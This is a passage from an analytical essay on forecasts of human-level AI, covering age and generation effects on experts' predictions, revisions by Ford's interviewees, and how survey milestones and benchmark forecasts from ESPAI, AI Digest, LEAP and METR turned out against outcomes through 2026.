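Older and younger respondents may differ for either of two reasons. People may become more cautious as they age, or the older generation may always have been more cautious, perhaps because its members trained during a period of setbacks in AI. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because a respondent's age determines their year of birth.

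Asking the same people again removes the differences between generations, but it doesn't separate the effect of growing older from the effect of events in the meantime. The 49 people asked again in 2019 were three years older than in 2016, but they had also seen three more years of AI research.

Repeating the survey with new people of every age might seem to solve this, but it doesn't do so completely. Suppose that in 2018 a 40-year-old expects to wait 40 years and a 70-year-old expects to wait 70. Under one explanation, each year of age adds a year to the wait. Under another, age has no effect, but each generation expects to wait one year less for every year later it was born. Now suppose that disappointing events between 2018 and 2028 add ten years to everyone's forecast under the second explanation. In 2028 the two explanations predict these waits:

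| Year of birth | Age in 2028 | Effect of ageing only | Generation, plus ten years from events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 40 | 40 years | 30 + 10 = 40 years |
| 1978 | 50 | 50 years | 40 + 10 = 50 years |
| 1948 | 80 | 80 years | 70 + 10 = 80 years |

The explanations lead to identical predictions, and more surveys would not help distinguish them if events kept adding a year to the forecasts each year. This is because age always equals the year of the survey minus the year of birth, so any steady effect of one of the three can be rewritten as a combination of effects of the other two. Choosing between the explanations requires evidence from outside the survey, or changes too sudden for ageing to have caused them.

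Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the typical predicted wait for HLMI fell by 12.5 years among respondents who named years. Nobody aged more than about 16 months in that time, and the two samples of conference authors came from much the same generation. Of age, generation and events, only events could plausibly have caused the drop, which is far larger than any difference surveys have found over a whole career.

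Evidence about generations is thinner. The AI pioneers' reputation for optimism may come from the few who made their predictions in public. All six of the MIRI collection's predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that a larger early survey, presumably Michie's, does not show the same optimism.

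### Ford's interviewees since 2018

The people Ford interviewed are all eight years older now, and several of the best-known predict earlier dates for human-level AI than they did then. If experience in AI reliably made people more pessimistic, most of the group should have moved to later dates.

Hinton gave Ford a range of 2028 to 2118 for a two-hour Turing test. In May 2023, aged 75, he told The New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further, and that he no longer believed this. In a Twitter post the same month he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. The early end of his range was still 2028, but the late end had moved from 2118 to 2043. The new range was also for a harder milestone, machines that overtake people rather than ones that pass for a person in conversation.

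Bengio, who is 16 years younger than Hinton, changed his mind at the same time. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could come within a few years or decades. LeCun also shortened his forecast. In October 2024 he said human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, although he still thought it would need methods other than today's language models.

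Hassabis has given some of the earliest dates. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that he expected AGI within two to three years. As the head of an AI company, he has an interest in the technology's success, but he also sees systems before the public does. 80,000 Hours argues that people in his position have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if they have been too optimistic. It says AI will probably advance more slowly than they expect, though "maybe only by a few years".

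Kurzweil has not changed his prediction. He first gave the date 2029 in 1999, when he was 51, and repeated it in a book in 2024, when he was 76. His expected wait shrank from 30 years to five because he kept the same date while time passed, though someone looking only at the waits would see a clear example of the Maes-Garreau law.

Brooks, by contrast, wished by 2019 that he had given Ford a later date. He has remained a sceptic, and in September 2025 he published an essay arguing that today's humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands as people do.

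These revisions don't disprove Ford's suggestion, because he was comparing people of different ages at a single time. Older researchers could still expect later dates than younger ones if both groups had moved their dates closer by the same amount. The people who discuss their dates in public also aren't a fair sample of the 23, since changed opinions make news and unchanged ones seldom do. But Hinton, who was seven years older than Brooks and had been through the same disappointments, moved his date much closer, while Brooks did not. Hinton had watched language models do things he had expected to take decades, whereas Brooks, a roboticist, was still waiting for a machine with human dexterity.

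## How the surveys' shorter-range forecasts turned out

Most forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored yet because their dates are still in the future. Among the main surveys, only Michie's 1972 survey had a median date that has passed. That date was 2022, when no machine had the intelligence of an adult human. A few dates by which respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level AI have also passed, such as 2025 for HLMI in the 2016 ESPAI. HLMI had not arrived by then, but this is a very weak test because a 10% chance of arrival means a 90% chance of no arrival.

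The ESPAI respondents also estimated when AI would reach much narrower milestones, such as winning at poker and folding laundry. Some of those dates have passed, and AI has already reached a few milestones that respondents expected to take decades.

### Seven milestones from the AI Impacts surveys

Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't see what a lab could do, so a milestone counts as reached in the table only once somebody has publicly shown an AI system doing what the survey described. It counts as late if nobody had done so a year after the forecast date, since a lab might need that year to build the system. The verdicts in the first five rows come from Levermore (2023), who checked all 32 of the 2016 milestones in February 2023.

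| Milestone | Survey | 50% year | Outcome | Against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | Reached; a program beat leading professionals in 2019 | About on time |
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not reached by February 2023 | Late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not reached by February 2023 | Late |
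| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a person | 2016 | 2024 | Reached by February 2023 | Early |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2016 | 2024 | Reached by February 2023 | Early |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2016 and 2023 | 2059 and 2045 | Largely reached in 2026 | Decades early |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved mathematics problem | 2023 | 2050 | Reached in September 2026 | 24 years early |

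The forecasts' largest errors are in mathematics. The 2023 question gave the Millennium Prize problems as examples. Each of the seven carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. In November AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

The survey question required a solution "without more input from humans", but the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Even if Buckmaster is right, the forecast was far too late, because respondents did not expect a machine to come anywhere near this for decades. According to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the fourth ESPAI wave asked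 over 1,000 researchers the same kind of question in December 2024. Their median forecast was about 2054, but the solution arrived 21 months after the survey.

The theorem milestone is harder to judge. It requires a machine to prove publishable theorems routinely and to think of the theorems itself. AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026, as Todd notes, but people had posed them.

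Both late milestones involve handling objects, either real laundry or the simulated objects in Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. The delay in Angry Birds is weak evidence of slow progress, because a leading lab may have been able to beat the best players but never tried. The delay in folding laundry is better evidence, because a robot that did it well would be worth a lot of money.

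### All 32 milestones of 2016

Seven hand-picked milestones can be misleading, but Levermore assessed all 32. He judged that AI had reached 10 of them by February 2023, with a 90% chance that the right number was between 7 and 15. The experts' forecasts implied about nine.

Levermore used only the answers of people who had named years. Their median forecasts gave eight milestones at least an even chance of being reached by his cut-off date, and AI had reached four of them. The other four were laundry and three kinds of computer game. AI reached six milestones before the year forecast for an even chance, and five of those involved language or code.

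Levermore graded the forecasts using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gets 0.25. The experts got 0.21. Their score worsened to about 0.27 when Levermore made every predicted wait 1.5 times longer, and to 0.29 when he made every wait 1.5 times shorter. So up to early 2023, the experts were neither much too optimistic nor much too pessimistic.

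The experts were less good at picking which milestones would come first. A forecaster who gave all 32 the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.216, almost as good as the experts' 0.21. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because Levermore rounded their probabilities down to the nearest one they had stated. He thinks shortcuts like this made their score 5 to 10% worse.

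### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by the website AI Digest that asked what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and got 421 respondents, mainly through posts on X and the site's newsletter.

These respondents were very different from the ESPAI's conference authors. Half expected HLMI, as the ESPAI defines it, by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI. Of those, 80% had five years or less, which leaves only about 15% of all respondents with more. People who follow a newsletter about fast AI progress probably expect it to continue, so these results don't show that inexperience leads to early dates.

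| Measure at the end of 2025 | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
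| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and had mixed results on everything else. They underestimated revenue by almost half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise to "high" its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but Epoch AI judges that it did.

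The FrontierMath result was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. The nearly perfect 40% comes from pooling the two groups.

The revenue error has a simpler explanation. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, and the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

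About a third of respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, close to the intended 80%, but for revenue only 58% did.

### LEAP on mathematics and time horizons

In 2025 LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030, according to Aigazine, and a 60% chance by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

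The timing of this event is more surprising than the event itself, which the panel had given a 20% chance. It happened little more than a year after the panel answered, and if the 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2030, only about 4% falls in that first year or so. Todd, who is on the panel, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, one of Ford's interviewees, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

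In spring 2026 LEAP asked about METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures the length of a task, usually a software task, by how long it takes a human expert. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time. LEAP asked about the 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

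| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Year the 80% horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this measurement was already within the range of the three groups' medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

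To grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every seven months. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The experts had therefore assumed about half the actual rate of growth.

METR's latest figure, also from that update, is a horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success. It can't be compared directly with the forecast of 3.4 hours, which was for 80% success. It also comes from a new set of harder tasks. METR had warned that its old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

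If the 80% horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it passed eight hours in October, years before any of the three groups expected. That rate may be too high, since Todd had forecast six hours for the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine, and wrote in late October that this seemed on track. Even six hours would be well above the panel's medians.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the evidence that the panel misjudged the speed of growth is stronger than the evidence for the length of any one horizon.

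### Who has been most accurate

In October 2026 Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, checked about 18 months of forecasts against benchmark scores, revenue, AI use at work and progress in mathematics. The forecasts were medians from LEAP, his own predictions and public statements by AI company leaders. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that experts had underestimated it by less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He wrote that what the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

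Some forecasts were much too low. Todd expected a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected, but AI reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

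Todd's ranking of the groups is less certain than his finding that most forecasts were too low. Company leaders didn't answer the same questions as the panel, and his window of six to 18 months favors them. He also chose the questions and scored the forecasts himself. Many of the outcomes depend on the same few AI models, so one unexpectedly good model can make several forecasts wrong. On METR's time horizon, the superforecasters' medians were slightly better than the experts'.

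An earlier comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, scores forecasts from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, in which superforecasters and experts answered the same questions. The accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was small and not statistically significant. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that continued the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

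Nobody has published data showing whether people forecast AI more accurately when they name years or when they give probabilities for set dates. Grace and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that they did not know which was more accurate. Levermore scored only people who had named years, because the earliest date in the probability questions was ten years after the survey. That date passed in mid-2026, so researchers could now score both halves of the 2016 survey. People who name years usually give earlier dates, so they should do better on milestones that came early, such as those in mathematics, and worse on milestones that came late.

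There are no published data on accuracy by age either. Levermore scored the group's medians, which can't show whether older or younger respondents did better. Epoch AI compared people by when they expected HLMI, not by age or experience.

### From near milestones to human-level AI

In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expected HLMI by 2030 had an average score of −0.014 for their forecasts of AI research benchmarks, and people who expected it later had 0.059, where higher is better. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. If the two groups forecast 2025 about equally well, their short-term results give almost no reason to prefer either group's HLMI date.

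This can happen because people who expect the same benchmark scores may disagree about how much those scores matter. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, who has expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Erdil could predict every score correctly and still think that the tests don't cover much of human work.

The failures in mathematics are more informative, but what they imply for HLMI depends on which tasks respondents thought would come last. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it arrives with the slowest one. If *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on are the years in which machines master each task, then

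*T*(HLMI) = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ).

In the 2023 survey, the unsolved mathematics problem had the latest date of all 39 tasks. Its 50% year was 2050, later than the 2047 for HLMI, which is inconsistent if HLMI includes solving such problems. Respondents who saw advanced mathematics as the last obstacle should now expect HLMI much sooner. Those who saw physical work as the last obstacle have less reason to revise their forecasts, since the survey's date for wiring a new house was 2040 and robots were already behind the forecast for laundry.

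LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so early success in mathematics and programming should affect its date more. But answers in those fields are unusually easy to check, which makes it easier to train models on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own work and none met its standard for an employee.

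How far the LEAP date should move depends on why the panelists expected AGI to take so long. They expected models to reach the eight-hour horizon in 2030 and gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2057, so 27 of the 31 years come after that milestone. If models reach the horizon in 2026 but the remaining obstacles still take 27 years, AGI arrives only four years earlier, in 2053. If the remaining obstacles also take half as long as the panelists assumed, as the time horizon did, the 27 years shrink to 13 or 14 and the date moves to around 2040.
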